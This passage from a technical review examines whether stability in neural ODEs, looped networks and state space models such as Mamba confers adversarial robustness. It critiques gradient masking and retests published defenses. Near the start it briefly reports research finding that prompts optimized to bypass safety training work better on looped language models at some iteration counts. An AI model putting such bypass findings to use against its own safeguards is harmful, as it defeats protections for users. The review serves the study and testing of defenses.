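In another test, closer to an input perturbation, they added random noise to the initial representation of the text and measured how far the final state moved. The final state moved less in the mixed loop at every noise level. However, the states of the standard loop grew about fivefold between the first and last iterations, while those of the mixed loop shrank to about two thirds of their size. The readout rescales every state to a standard size before predicting the next token, so part of the difference in distance may have no effect on the prediction.

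Adversarial tests of looped models are still rare. *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that more iterations made Ouro models safer on plain harmful requests but could make them more vulnerable to prompts optimized to bypass their safety training. These models were not constrained to contract, so the result concerns the number of iterations rather than how stable the models are.

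## Neural differential equations as a defense against adversarial inputs

A neural ODE takes its input once, as the starting state, and then follows a learned differential equation dx/dt = f(x) until a fixed time T. In image classifiers, a convolutional network called the feature extractor usually first turns the image into a shorter vector of features, which becomes the starting state x(0). The differential equation then determines x(T), and a final layer predicts the label from x(T). The equation receives no input after time 0, so an attack on the image can affect it only by changing the starting state. Classical stability theory deals with this kind of disturbance, which is why many researchers expected neural ODEs to be robust.

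The simplest stable differential equation, dx/dt = −x, has the same flaw as the starting-state network in the first section. By time 3, it shrinks a perturbation of 0.1 to about 0.005, but it also shrinks a gap of 1 between the features of two classes to about 0.05, so the perturbation is still a tenth of the gap. To produce scores as far apart as before, the final layer must multiply the state by about 20, which also restores the perturbation to its original size. A useful equation has to pull together the features of images in the same class while keeping different classes apart, but an equation that contracts everywhere also pulls different classes together.

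The feature extractor can also make the defense fail before the equation starts. If it magnifies a change of 0.1 in the image to a change of 2 in the features, the starting state may already lie among the features of another class. The equation then takes that state to the same place as the features of a genuine image of that class. A proof about the equation alone therefore doesn't bound the effect of a change to the image.

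### TisODE and trajectories that cannot cross

Yan, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Robustness of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, compared neural ODE classifiers with convolutional networks (CNNs) of about the same size. Both had the same feature extractor and final layer, but the neural ODE had a differential equation in place of the CNN's residual block. The researchers solved this equation by Euler's method in steps of 0.1 up to time 1, which amounts to ten small residual updates that share their weights.

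The neural ODEs were more robust, and Yan and colleagues explained this with a theorem. If f has a Lipschitz constant, two different solutions of the same differential equation never meet. In one dimension, a trajectory that starts between two others therefore stays between them, so the final state for a slightly perturbed input lies between the final states for the inputs on either side of it.

However, the theorem doesn't limit how far apart neighboring trajectories end up. Under dx/dt = 5x, trajectories never cross, yet two that start 0.01 apart are about 1.5 apart at time 1. In two or more dimensions, trajectories can also go around each other, so they don't confine one another. Since the theorem holds for every neural ODE of this kind, it can't be used to tell robust ones from fragile ones.

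Yan and colleagues then proposed the time-invariant steady neural ODE (TisODE). In this design, the function f depends only on the state, not on time, and training penalizes movement of the state between times T and 2T. Suppose a perturbed starting state lies on the original trajectory, at the point that the original reaches at time T′. The perturbed run then follows the same path T′ ahead of the original, so at time T it is where the original will be at time T + T′. If the state hardly moves after time T, the two runs have nearly the same state at time T.

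This argument covers very few perturbations. A trajectory is a curve, so at the starting state it accounts for only one of the dozens or hundreds of directions in which an attacker could displace the features. *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks* (Kang, Ding and colleagues, 2021) gives the simple counterexample dx/dt = 0. This equation meets every condition, since its trajectories never cross and the state stays constant after time T, but every perturbation reaches the final layer at full size.

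The penalty's measured benefit was correspondingly small. The table gives accuracy under PGD on images that the networks classified correctly without an attack. All the networks had also trained on images with random noise.

| Accuracy under PGD | MNIST, 0.2 | MNIST, 0.3 | House numbers, 5/255 | ImageNet subset, 5/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNN | 32.9% | 0.0% | 14.0% | 11.2% |
| Neural ODE | 64.7% | 13.0% | 27.2% | 12.3% |
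| TisODE | 67.4% | 13.2% | 28.2% | 14.5% |

On the digits and house numbers, most of the gain came from replacing the residual block with a differential equation. The penalty added between 0.2 and 2.7 points. Yan and colleagues used only gradient-based attacks, so some gradient masking is possible. Their solver used fixed steps, which rules out the masking caused by adaptive solvers. When Kang and colleagues repeated the MNIST comparison at perturbation size 0.3 without noisy training images, accuracy under PGD was 1.8% for TisODE and 1.6% for the plain neural ODE.

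### SONet and skew-symmetric weights

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, built stability into the weights. Their network, SONet, pairs the state x with a second vector z:

dx/dt = σ(−Wᵀz − γx)

dz/dt = σ(Wx − γz)

Here σ is an increasing activation function, W is a trained matrix, and γ is a small damping constant. In the feature-extracting blocks, both vectors start at the block's input, and the output is the final value of z. Because W appears in one equation and −Wᵀ in the other, the combined weight matrix is skew-symmetric (it equals minus its own transpose).

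Huang and colleagues offer a proof that this system is Lyapunov stable when γ is positive. But the theorem doesn't show how small an input change must be to keep the output within a given distance of the original output. The proof also relies on the eigenvalues of the Jacobian having negative real parts, the test that Kozachkov and colleagues warn is not enough for nonlinear systems.

Without σ and γ, the dynamics are a pure rotation, like Haber and Ruthotto's example with eigenvalues i and −i. A perturbation of 0.1 stays at 0.1, and classes that start 1 apart stay 1 apart. The linearized design avoids the collapse caused by dx/dt = −x but, like that equation, it leaves the ratio of perturbation to class separation unchanged. Damping would shrink differences, but Huang and colleagues set γ to 0 in their experiments, so their theorem doesn't cover the networks they tested.

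The first results nevertheless looked excellent. The task was CIFAR-10, and the attacker could change each color value by up to 0.031, or about 8/255. Huang and colleagues used only ordinary images to train SONet and a ten-layer ResNet in which a stabilized block replaced just the first layer. For comparison, they trained an ordinary ResNet with TRADES, a form of adversarial training.

| Accuracy | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps | Carlini-Wagner | SPSA |
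| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SONet | 89.4% | 61.6% | 24.3% | 11.2% | 15.1% |
| ResNet with one stabilized block | 91.6% | 62.4% | 55.4% | 0% | 11.7% |
| ResNet with TRADES | 76.3% | 45.2% | 44.7% | 39.8% | 66.0% |

Under 20 steps of PGD, SONet was 16 points more accurate than adversarial training, and it was also 13 points more accurate on clean images. The result reverses under the attacks in the last two columns, Carlini-Wagner and SPSA. Carlini-Wagner uses gradients of the margin between class scores instead of the usual cross-entropy loss. SPSA estimates a promising direction without the network's gradients, by comparing its outputs for randomly shifted copies of the image. Because SPSA has less information than PGD, it should do less damage. It did less than PGD to the TRADES network but far more to SONet.

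The PGD results already contained warning signs. Increasing the attack from 20 steps to 1,000 lowered SONet's accuracy by 37 points and the TRADES network's by less than one, so the 20-step attack on SONet was far from converged. The ResNet with a single stabilized block also withstood the attack much better than the network built entirely from such blocks, which is hard to explain if stability causes the robustness.

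### How adaptive solvers mask gradients

A computer solves a differential equation in steps. A fixed-step solver uses the same steps for every input. An adaptive solver estimates its error and adjusts each step to keep that error within a tolerance, so different inputs can get different steps. SONet used an adaptive solver called DOPRI5. To test whether the choice of solver mattered, Huang and colleagues put the stabilized block into a larger ResNet and trained it separately with each of several solvers. They did the same with an ordinary neural ODE without stabilization.

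| Network | Solver | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stabilized | Euler, fixed steps | 94.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Stabilized | Runge-Kutta, fixed steps | 92.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Stabilized | DOPRI5, tolerance 0.1 | 94.2% | 71.2% | 63.2% |
| Stabilized | DOPRI5, tolerance 0.001 | 94.3% | 63.9% | 46.2% |
| Not stabilized | Euler, fixed steps | 87.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Not stabilized | Runge-Kutta, fixed steps | 87.8% | 0% | 0% |
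| Not stabilized | DOPRI5, tolerance 0.1 | 87.4% | 42.7% | 13.1% |
| Not stabilized | DOPRI5, tolerance 0.001 | 87.5% | 36.2% | 7.8% |

The stabilized network had between 58% and 67% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD with two other adaptive solvers. Stabilization provided no protection with fixed steps, and even the unstabilized network appeared fairly robust with an adaptive solver.

A fixed-step solver may destroy the stability of the equation it approximates, as Euler's method does for a rotation. For dx/dt = −z and dz/dt = x, one Euler step of length 1, the length used here, multiplies every distance by √2, so states spiral outward. But a fourth-order Runge-Kutta step of the same length changes distances by less than 1%, and the Runge-Kutta network's accuracy also fell to 0%. Trained weights may rotate states faster than this, which would make the approximation worse. This concern doesn't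 apply to the Carlini-Wagner and SPSA results, because those attacks defeated networks that used the adaptive solver DOPRI5.

Huang and colleagues suggest that the changing step sizes disturb the gradients. At a tolerance of 0.1, DOPRI5's first step had length 0.262 at the start of a PGD attack and 0.244 after 1,000 iterations, so successive gradients came from slightly different calculations. This is probably only part of the explanation, because the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded with gradients computed through the same solver. The choice of loss must matter too. When a network's class scores are far apart, the cross-entropy loss is almost flat, while the margin between the scores still has a usable slope. But the loss alone can't account for the masking, since PGD with cross-entropy defeated the fixed-step networks.

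Some defenses use a mismatch between solver settings. *Improving the robustness of neural ODEs with minimal weight perturbation* (De Marinis, Guglielmi and colleagues, 2025) describes work by Carrara and colleagues in which a neural ODE was more robust when its solver had a looser tolerance at inference than in training. The attacker typically used the training tolerance. The mismatch protects against an attacker who doesn't know the inference tolerance, but the attacker's gradients then come from a different calculation than the one that produces the label, so the result is an unreliable measure of worst-case robustness.

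### SODEF and stable resting states

Kang and colleagues wanted the equation to remove perturbations, not just preserve their size. Their design, SODEF, places the features of clean images close to stable resting states. Training pushes f(x(0)) toward zero, so that the features start almost at rest. It also pushes each diagonal entry of the Jacobian there to be negative and larger in magnitude than the other entries in its row combined. For example, the matrix [[−3, 1], [2, −4]] meets this condition, and its eigenvalues are −2 and −5. All eigenvalues of any matrix that meets it have negative real parts, so if the features are exactly at rest, nearby states converge to them. Checking the entries takes much less computation than finding the eigenvalues.

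SODEF is also designed to preserve the separation between classes, which dx/dt = −x destroys. Its final layer assigns each class a fixed vector of length 1, and Kang and colleagues choose the vectors to make the angles between them as large as possible. For ten classes, the angle between any two is about 96 degrees. Adding only this layer to an ordinary neural ODE raised accuracy on MNIST from 31% to 53% under a one-step attack, but left accuracy under PGD at 0.3%.

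Kang and colleagues prove that when features fill a continuous region, not every possible feature vector can be a stable resting state. In one dimension, for example, if f has a slope of −1 throughout an interval, it can be zero at only one point of that interval, because the states around an attracting point have to move toward it. SODEF therefore imposes its conditions only on average. Under further assumptions, some equation meets these conditions and has at least one stable resting state for each class. But this doesn't show whether training will find such an equation, how large the basins will be, or whether the features of a given image and its perturbed versions will lie in the same basin.

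Kang and colleagues added SODEF to a network trained with TRADES and report that its CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 53.7% to 57.8% for changes of up to 8/255 per color value, and from 59.4% to 67.8% for perturbations with a Euclidean length of up to 0.5. On CIFAR-100, without adversarial training, the result depended on how long the equation ran. In the table, APGD is the version of PGD that AutoAttack uses, and Square is AutoAttack's gradient-free search.

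| Integration time T | 1 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 88.0% | 88.2% | 88.0% | 87.9% | 88.0% | 88.1% |
| APGD, cross-entropy loss | 17.2% | 21.1% | 23.7% | 69.7% | 85.3% | 86.9% |
| Square | 84.7% | 87.1% | 87.2% | 86.9% | 86.3% | 86.8% |
| AutoAttack | 2.0% | 4.9% | 4.3% | 30.7% | 78.8% | 79.1% |

Kang and colleagues take this as a sign that the state needs time to converge. Gradient masking seems a more likely explanation. The improvement was against attacks that follow gradients, and nearly all of it appeared between times 6 and 8. As shown earlier, longer runs make gradients vanish inside a basin without moving its boundary. Square's success rate hardly depended on T. High accuracy under Square isn't evidence of robustness either, because a network with no differential equation also kept 84.5% accuracy under Square but fell to 0% under AutoAttack.

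A second experiment supports the same conclusion. Kang and colleagues created adversarial CIFAR-10 images against a ResNet-18 without a differential equation and tested SODEF on them. Its accuracy under PGD was 34%, compared with 56% when the attack targeted SODEF directly. An attacker with full access to a network should do at least as well as one with access only to a substitute, so the direct attack missed damaging perturbations. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that gradient masking may be the reason. They reply that 34% is still much higher than the 3% to 4% that other neural ODEs achieved, but those networks faced direct attacks, so the comparison favors SODEF.

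### Retesting SODEF and closed-loop control

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) retested nine defenses, including SODEF, that run an iterative calculation for each input. SODEF's developers had attacked its TRADES version both directly and with images made against the TRADES network alone. Croce and colleagues found that this transfer attack was much weaker than it looked. AutoAttack, which made these images, returns an image unchanged if it fails to fool the network or if the network already misclassifies the original. The TRADES network resisted the attack on about 54% of images and misclassified another 15% from the start, so about two thirds of the transferred images were unperturbed. AutoAttack also doesn't push an image farther once the predicted label has changed.

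Croce and colleagues instead ran 100 steps of APGD against the TRADES network with several losses. They kept every perturbed image, including those that failed to fool the network.

| Accuracy on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images | TRADES alone, AutoAttack | With SODEF, AutoAttack images transferred | With SODEF, APGD images transferred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 8/255 per color value | 53.9% | 60.9% | 52.2% |
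| Euclidean length up to 0.5 | 59.1% | 66.8% | 58.2% |

The difference between 53.9% and 52.2% is only 17 images, which is weak evidence that SODEF makes the network worse, but the reported improvement disappeared. The attack also did not use SODEF's weights, so an attack designed for the full network might lower the figures further.

Closed-loop control, another of the nine defenses, applies the idea of a stable trajectory to an ordinary image classifier. Chen and colleagues, who proposed it in 2021, treat the network's layers as time steps and the layers' outputs as its trajectory. For clean images, these outputs lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the full space. The defense learns this surface from training data. When a new image arrives, the defense adds a correction to each layer's output. It adjusts these corrections by gradient descent to bring the trajectory closer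 to the surface, which in effect turns the set of normal trajectories into an attractor.

The trained networks were not public, so Croce and colleagues trained their own and attacked it with changes of up to 2/255. When they computed the attack on the uncorrected network, the defense kept 34.5% accuracy, less than the 50% its developers had reported. The developers had argued that an attack on the full defense was impractical because the attacker would have to drive the corrections to zero and differentiate through the whole optimization. Croce and colleagues instead let the defense choose its corrections at each step, held these fixed, and computed the gradient through the final pass only. With this approximate gradient, PGD reduced accuracy to 9.5% and APGD to 5.6%, compared with 0% for the same network without the defense.

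The shape of the attractor may explain the failure. Clean images of every class produce trajectories near the same surface. If a perturbation moves the trajectory along that surface toward the region of another class, the defense has little to correct. The line attractors described earlier have the same weakness because they remove disturbances across the line but not along it.

### Limiting growth with the logarithmic norm

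More recent work asks less of the equation. De Marinis and colleagues argue that strict contraction makes a classifier less accurate, so they let perturbations grow by a limited factor. Their basic equation is dx/dt = σ(Ax + b), where the slope of σ lies between 0.1 and 1. Its Jacobian is DA, where D is a diagonal matrix of slopes. The logarithmic norm is another name for the matrix measure μ, the fastest momentary rate of stretching. For Euclidean distance, it equals the largest eigenvalue of (M + Mᵀ)/2 for a matrix M. If δ is the largest logarithmic norm of DA over all permitted slopes, then

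‖x₁(T) − x₂(T)‖ ≤ e^(δT)‖x₁(0) − x₂(0)‖

A negative δ means contraction, while with δ = 1 a perturbation can grow by a factor of about 2.7 by time 1. Unlike a condition on eigenvalues, this bound accounts for temporary growth. The matrix [[−1, 10], [0, −1]] has −1 as its only eigenvalue, but its logarithmic norm is 4, so a perturbation can initially grow at rate 4.

De Marinis and colleagues first train the network normally, then find the smallest change to A that lowers δ to a chosen target. They fix the new A and retrain the other layers. For MNIST, the feature extractor is a single matrix A₁ and the final layer has norm 1, so the Lipschitz constant from image to class probabilities is at most e^δ‖A₁‖. This bound includes the feature extractor, which SODEF's stability argument doesn't cover. However, the method keeps ‖A₁‖ at its value from ordinary training, so a small δ doesn't guarantee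 a small Lipschitz constant.

The table compares the method with an ordinary neural ODE and with dx/dt = −Aᵀσ(Ax + b), under which the distance between any two states cannot grow. The attack was the one-step fast gradient sign method.

| Accuracy | MNIST, clean | MNIST, 0.1 | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, 0.006 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary neural ODE | 97.7% | 14.3% | 74.6% | 32.1% |
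| No growth possible | 90.2% | 55.6% | 75.2% | 41.0% |
| Limited growth | 97.7% | 61.9% | 76.2% | 47.3% |

On MNIST, the equation that allowed no growth lost more than seven points of accuracy on clean images, while the one that allowed limited growth lost none, which supports the argument for keeping some ability to stretch. The accuracy figures for limited growth overstate the method's performance, though, because De Marinis and colleagues chose the best δ separately for each attack size. The 97.7% and the 61.9% may therefore come from different networks, whereas in practice a single network would have to handle every attack size. The one-step attack is also weak, and the CIFAR-10 perturbations were only about a fifth of the usual 8/255.

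In *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs*, Kuehn and Wöhrer (2026) trained neural ODEs to separate two classes of points in the plane. To find where perturbations grow, they computed the finite-time Lyapunov exponent for each starting point. The exponents were highest in a narrow ridge along the boundary between the classes. A confident classifier needs such a ridge because points on opposite sides of the boundary can start very close together but must end up far apart.

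Their training method lowered the ridge by penalizing large exponents early in the run, which takes less computation than a penalty over the full time interval. But a lower ridge only makes the output change more gradually near the boundary, and an attacker can still change the label by crossing it. Suppose the label is the sign of the final state. The equations dx/dt = x and dx/dt = 0.1x have exponents of 1 and 0.1, but an attacker has to move a starting state of 0.3 by the same 0.3 to change the label under either one. Robust accuracy improves only if the training also moves the boundary away from the data, and experiments on two-dimensional toy data can't show whether it does so for images.

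### Fitting the basins to the classes

Luo, Zou and Huang (2025) argue in *Learning Aligned Stability in Neural ODEs Reconciling Accuracy with Robustness* that earlier designs failed because they imposed stability in the wrong places. Stability across the whole space draws all classes toward one resting state and shrinks the gaps between them. SODEF makes each training image its own resting state, although the label depends on the class's basin of attraction. Other work used forward invariance, meaning that no trajectory starting inside a given region can leave it, but chose the form of the regions in advance.

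In the design by Luo and colleagues, Zubov-Net, each class i has a resting state and a learned function W_i, which is 0 at the resting state and rises toward 1 at the edge of the basin. The network chooses the class with the smallest W_i, so the same functions describe the basins and decide the label. By a theorem of Zubov, the region where W_i is below 1 is exactly the basin if, together with some conditions on the shape of W_i,

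dW_i/dt = −Φ(x)(1 − W_i)

along every trajectory, where Φ is positive everywhere except at the resting state. Training penalizes deviations from this equation and pushes the regions of different classes apart.

If the deviation is exactly zero everywhere, Luo and colleagues obtain a certified radius for an image of class y:

ε = (1 − W_y(x(0)))/(L_φL_W)

where L_φ and L_W are the Lipschitz constants of the feature extractor and of W_y. With W_y = 0.2, L_φ = 20 and L_W = 1, for example, the radius would be 0.04. Images whose features lie deeper inside the basin get a larger radius.

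But the deviation can't be exactly zero in a network with two or more classes. Luo and colleagues prove that zero deviation would require the classes' regions not to overlap. They compute W_i as 1 − e^(−V_i), where V_i is finite for every state, so W_i is always below 1 and each class's region is the whole space. Training can make the deviation small, but the formula then gives an estimate rather than a certificate.

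In their attack experiments, Zubov-Net had the highest average accuracy on all four image datasets. On CIFAR-10, it led the best earlier stable design by about six points. But the results for the plain ResNet-18 in the same comparison cast doubt on the attacks. Ten steps of PGD left it with 52.5% accuracy at 8/255 and 52.0% at 16/255, so doubling the permitted change had almost no effect. A single gradient step reduced accuracy further, to 39.7% at 8/255, and another iterative attack, Jitter, reduced it to 6.9% at 16/255. Croce and colleagues list a one-step attack that beats a multi-step one as a sign of overestimated robustness. ResNet-18 contains no differential equation, so an adaptive solver can't be the cause. Because the averages include the PGD results, the six-point lead is hard to interpret.

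The results for random corruptions are more trustworthy, because noise and blur don't depend on the network's gradients. Averaged over eight kinds of corruption on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 73.7% for the ResNet-18, 74.4% for an ordinary neural ODE, 77.5% for SODEF and 78.6% for Zubov-Net. The two stable designs, SODEF and Zubov-Net, were also within about a point of the ResNet's accuracy on clean images. They gained about three to four points over the ordinary neural ODE on corrupted images, either because of their stability or because of something else in the way they train.

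## State space models and the cost of keeping memory

A neural ODE receives its input once, but a network that processes a long text or recording must retain early inputs while later ones arrive. The decay that removes old noise removes old information at the same rate.

In the one-number network x_{t+1} = λx_t + u_t, an input's effect shrinks to λ^k of its original size after k more steps. The gain to a perturbation repeated at every step is 1/(1 − λ), as derived earlier. With λ = 0.9, an input from 100 steps back keeps about 0.003% of its effect, and the gain is 10. With λ = 0.99, the same input keeps about 37%, but the gain is 100. Keeping half of an input's effect for k steps requires a gain of about 1.44k, so the gain grows in proportion to the length of the memory.

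Suppose a signal of size 1 arrived 100 steps ago in a very long sequence, and an attacker may shift every input by up to ε. The signal contributes λ^100 to the state, and the attacker can contribute up to ε/(1 − λ). So the attacker can cancel the signal once ε reaches λ^100(1 − λ).

| λ | Effect left after 100 steps | Gain to a persistent perturbation | Shift per step that cancels the signal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
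| 0.9 | 0.003% | 10 | 0.000003 |
| 0.99 | 37% | 100 | 0.0037 |
| 0.999 | 90% | 1,000 | 0.0009 |

The network is most robust at λ = 100/101, or about 0.99. Faster decay loses too much of the signal, and slower decay accumulates too much of the perturbation. But if the sequence starts with the signal, the attacker can perturb only the 100 later steps, and slower decay is always more robust. The attacker then needs a shift of 0.006 per step at λ = 0.99 and 0.01 at λ = 1, where the network does not contract.

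Practical networks have many state values with different decay rates, so they can both react quickly and remember, but each slowly decaying value has a large gain. A network that only has to store one of a few possibilities can avoid this large gain by resetting its state to an attractor after every step, which a linear recurrence cannot do.

### Stable networks have a limited context

A system has fading memory if inputs from the distant past have almost no effect on its present output. Contracting networks have this property, and Miller and Hardt used it to show that feedforward networks can approximate them.

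If a tanh network has contraction factor λ and input Lipschitz constant ℓ, starts at zero, and receives inputs no larger than B, its state never exceeds ℓB/(1 − λ) in size. A copy started from zero only k steps before the present, and given the same inputs from then on, begins at most that far from the original. After the k steps, the gap is at most λ^k ℓB/(1 − λ). With ℓB = 1, this bound falls below 0.01 after 66 steps if λ = 0.9, and after 917 if λ = 0.99. Since the copy uses only the last k inputs, it is equivalent to a feedforward network with k layers that share their weights. Miller and Hardt also prove that gradient descent with a shrinking step size finds nearly the same weights for both networks.

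The approximation also holds for perturbed inputs that stay within the size limit. If the two networks' outputs never differ by more than 0.01, an attack that changes the recurrent network's output by 0.5 must change the feedforward copy's output by at least 0.48. A feedforward network could therefore match the robustness of any contracting network, although training may be more likely to find a robust solution with one design than with the other.

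Miller and Hardt also measured how requiring contraction affects accuracy. Simple recurrent networks did about as well with the constraint as without it on language, music and travel queries. Constrained LSTMs matched unconstrained ones on music and nearly matched them on travel queries, but did worse on language. The constraint raised their perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 95.7 to 113.2 when predicting words.

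That gap may come more from the strict form of the constraint than from a need for long memory. When Miller and Hardt searched for pairs of states that stay apart, they found that the unconstrained LSTMs, which had no guarantee of stability, also contracted on real text, losing information about their earlier states over roughly 80 to 100 steps.

### Fixed decay and decay set by the input

Researchers developed state space models partly to lengthen this memory. An S4 layer starts from the linear differential equation dx/dt = Ax + Bu and advances it in steps of length Δ. For a single state value with A = −1 and B = 1, the update is

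x_t = e^(−Δ)x_{t−1} + (1 − e^(−Δ))u_t

Training sets A, B and Δ, and they stay the same for every input. As in the earlier continuous-time example, the gain to a persistent perturbation is 1 whatever the step length, because slower decay comes with a smaller input weight. Changing the step length therefore changes the scale of the conflict between memory and robustness but doesn't remove it. At a step of 0.01, the decay factor is about 0.99 and the signal enters at about 1% of its size. In a long sequence, an attacker can still cancel what remains of the signal after 100 steps by shifting every input by 0.0037.

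Slow decay does protect against perturbations that change quickly, although an attacker can choose a slow perturbation instead. In x_{t+1} = 0.99x_t + u_t, for example, a perturbation that alternates in sign has a gain of only about 0.5. Wang, Cai and colleagues prove in *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models* (2025) that a continuous-time S4 layer with negative real decay rates always suppresses fast changes in its input.

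Mamba, which Gu and Dao introduced in 2023, computes a new step length Δ_t from each input. A small step leaves the state almost unchanged, while a large step replaces it with the input. In principle, the network can therefore keep a memory without accumulating perturbations from irrelevant inputs. Suppose it stores a signal of 1 with a large step and then processes 100 irrelevant inputs with steps of 0.0001. It keeps 99% of the signal, and shifting every irrelevant input by 0.1 moves the state by only about 0.001, provided that the shift does not change the step lengths.

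But the step lengths depend on the input, so an attacker can change them. Let Δ_t = ln(1 + e^(100u_t − 9.2)), a steep version of the function Mamba uses to keep steps positive. At u_t = 0, the step is about 0.0001. If the attacker raises a single input from 0 to 0.1, the step grows to 1.17 and the state falls from 1 to 0.38. If the step were fixed, the same perturbation would move the state by 0.00001.

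The layer is stable throughout this attack. Each input multiplies the gap between two states by e^(−Δ_t), which is always below 1. The input that erases the memory multiplies the gap by 0.31, so the attack works by making the layer contract more strongly.

For the same reason, proofs that Mamba is stable do little to show that it is robust to input perturbations. *Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners* (Halloran, Gulati and Roysdon, 2024) proves that the largest Lyapunov exponent of a Mamba layer is never positive and concludes that small changes do not grow exponentially over time. Like the exponents discussed earlier, this one does not include the direct effect of the input, which in Mamba includes the change in step length.

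Their experiments concerned rounding errors. Switching from a 32-bit number format to each of two 16-bit formats changed Mamba models' accuracy on a broad knowledge test by an average of 0.10 and 0.48 percentage points, compared with 0.13 and 0.41 for Pythia, a family of transformers trained on the same text. This is useful evidence for running Mamba on cheaper hardware, but rounding errors are tiny and aren't designed to cause mistakes.

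### Noise at the beginning and at the end

Memory still fades when the input sets the decay. Wang and colleagues prove that in both S4 and Mamba, an input's influence on later outputs falls at least exponentially with distance, at a rate set by the largest decay factor. They then tested the effect of this on CIFAR-10 photographs, which the models read as a sequence of 1,024 pixels before predicting the class. They used random noise to replace or corrupt 32 pixels at one end of the sequence.

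| Accuracy | No noise | Noise in first 32 pixels | Noise in last 32 pixels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mamba | 67.4% | 65.8% | 12.6% |
| RWKV | 47.4% | 46.6% | 15.0% |
| H3 | 65.4% | 65.4% | 56.9% |
| Transformer | 58.0% | 44.7% | 53.5% |

As the single-pulse calculation predicts, early noise barely affected the recurrent models, while late noise affected them more. Corrupting 3% of the pixels brought Mamba's accuracy close to the 10% expected from guessing. The transformer, which can access every pixel directly, was more sensitive to early noise. H3 lost far less accuracy than Mamba, so exponential forgetting alone does not determine the damage from late noise.

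To lengthen the memory, Wang and colleagues fixed one state value's decay factor at 1, so that it never decays, and another's at 0, so that it holds only the current input. This raised a four-layer Mamba's recall from 33.5% to 81.6% in a task with 256 pairs of items to remember. They measured recall, not robustness, and the two may conflict here because a value that never decays also retains noise.

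### Adversarial training and the concern about exploding errors

In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models*, Qi, Luo and colleagues (2024) tested perturbations chosen by an attacker on the same kind of pixel sequence. They compared S4, its variants DSS and S5, Mamba, and Mega, which combines a fixed-decay recurrence with attention, the mechanism transformers use to look back at earlier inputs. The attacker could change each color value by up to 0.031, about 8/255.

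After ordinary training, no model kept more than 1% accuracy under AutoAttack. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 after two kinds of adversarial training, TRADES and direct training on PGD examples.

| Model | Clean, TRADES | AutoAttack, TRADES | Clean, PGD training | AutoAttack, PGD training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S4 | 63.9% | 30.6% | 64.7% | 30.9% |
| DSS | 65.1% | 32.6% | 64.9% | 31.7% |
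| S5 | 57.7% | 26.6% | 53.9% | 28.9% |
| Mamba | 60.9% | 29.9% | 58.7% | 33.1% |
| Mega | 71.0% | 37.5% | 72.5% | 25.8% |

Qi and colleagues conclude that attention helps and that decay set by the input does not. The TRADES results support this, but with PGD training, Mamba was the most robust model under AutoAttack and Mega was the least robust. Mega also overfitted to the attacks used in training. During PGD training, its accuracy under PGD peaked at 40.5% and then fell to 30.7%.

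On MNIST digits, accuracy under PGD can greatly overstate how robust these models are. After PGD training, S4 classified 99.9% of the attacked images correctly but only 53% of the clean ones, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.3%. It had apparently learned to recognize traces of the PGD attack. After TRADES training, every model had at least 98% accuracy under PGD, but AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 89% for S4, 53% for Mamba and 11% for Mega.

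To explain why adversarial training helps so little, Qi and colleagues derive upper and lower bounds on the output error that a perturbation causes. For models with fixed decay, the lower bound is positive whenever the perturbation has a nonzero average, and they argue that training cannot reduce the error below it. But the bound depends on the weights, so training can lower it by shrinking the input and output weights, though this also weakens the model's response to useful inputs.

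Their concern about Mamba is that errors could explode when the step length approaches zero. The discretized input weight is

B̄ = (e^(ΔA) − I)(ΔA)^(−1)ΔB

and the inverse (ΔA)^(−1) grows without limit as Δ shrinks. Qi and colleagues infer that B̄ does too. However, the first factor shrinks just as fast. With A = −1, B = 1 and Δ = 0.001, the three factors are about −0.001, −1,000 and 0.001, and their product is about 0.001. As Δ approaches zero, so does B̄, which is why small steps make Mamba ignore its input.

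The measurements are still somewhat concerning. After TRADES training, the relative difference between clean and attacked signals grew more than 40-fold across Mamba's recurrent component, far more than in the fixed-decay models. A more plausible cause is that Mamba also computes its input and output weights from the input. Even with fixed step lengths, the output then scales with the cube of the input, so raising every input by 10% raises the output by 33%. Changes in step length can add to this increase.

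Qi and colleagues also added a small module that rescales the recurrence's output. In DSS with TRADES training, the best version raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 32.6% to 37.6%. With PGD training, the same module raised accuracy under PGD by about three points but lowered it under AutoAttack by about three, so some of that gain was specific to the PGD attack.

### Forecasting with feedback

A forecasting model can feed its own predictions back in as inputs, which gives errors another way to grow. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, study SpaceTime, whose encoder reads the last ℓ values of a series, u, and whose decoder then produces h forecasts, y. They reduce the encoder and decoder to one linear layer each, so that y = Hu for some matrix H. The largest change in y that a perturbation of u with Euclidean norm 1 can cause is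 then exactly the largest singular value of H.

The entry of H that connects input j to forecast i is

H_ij = C̄(Ā + B̄K̄)^i Σ Ā^(ℓ−1−k) B̄CA^(k−j)B, summed over k = j, …, ℓ−1

where A, B and C belong to the encoder, the barred matrices belong to the decoder, and K̄ computes the decoder's next input from its state. Powers of A and Ā carry a perturbation through the input window. If either matrix has a spectral radius above 1, which engineers call open-loop instability, the error bound can grow exponentially with ℓ.

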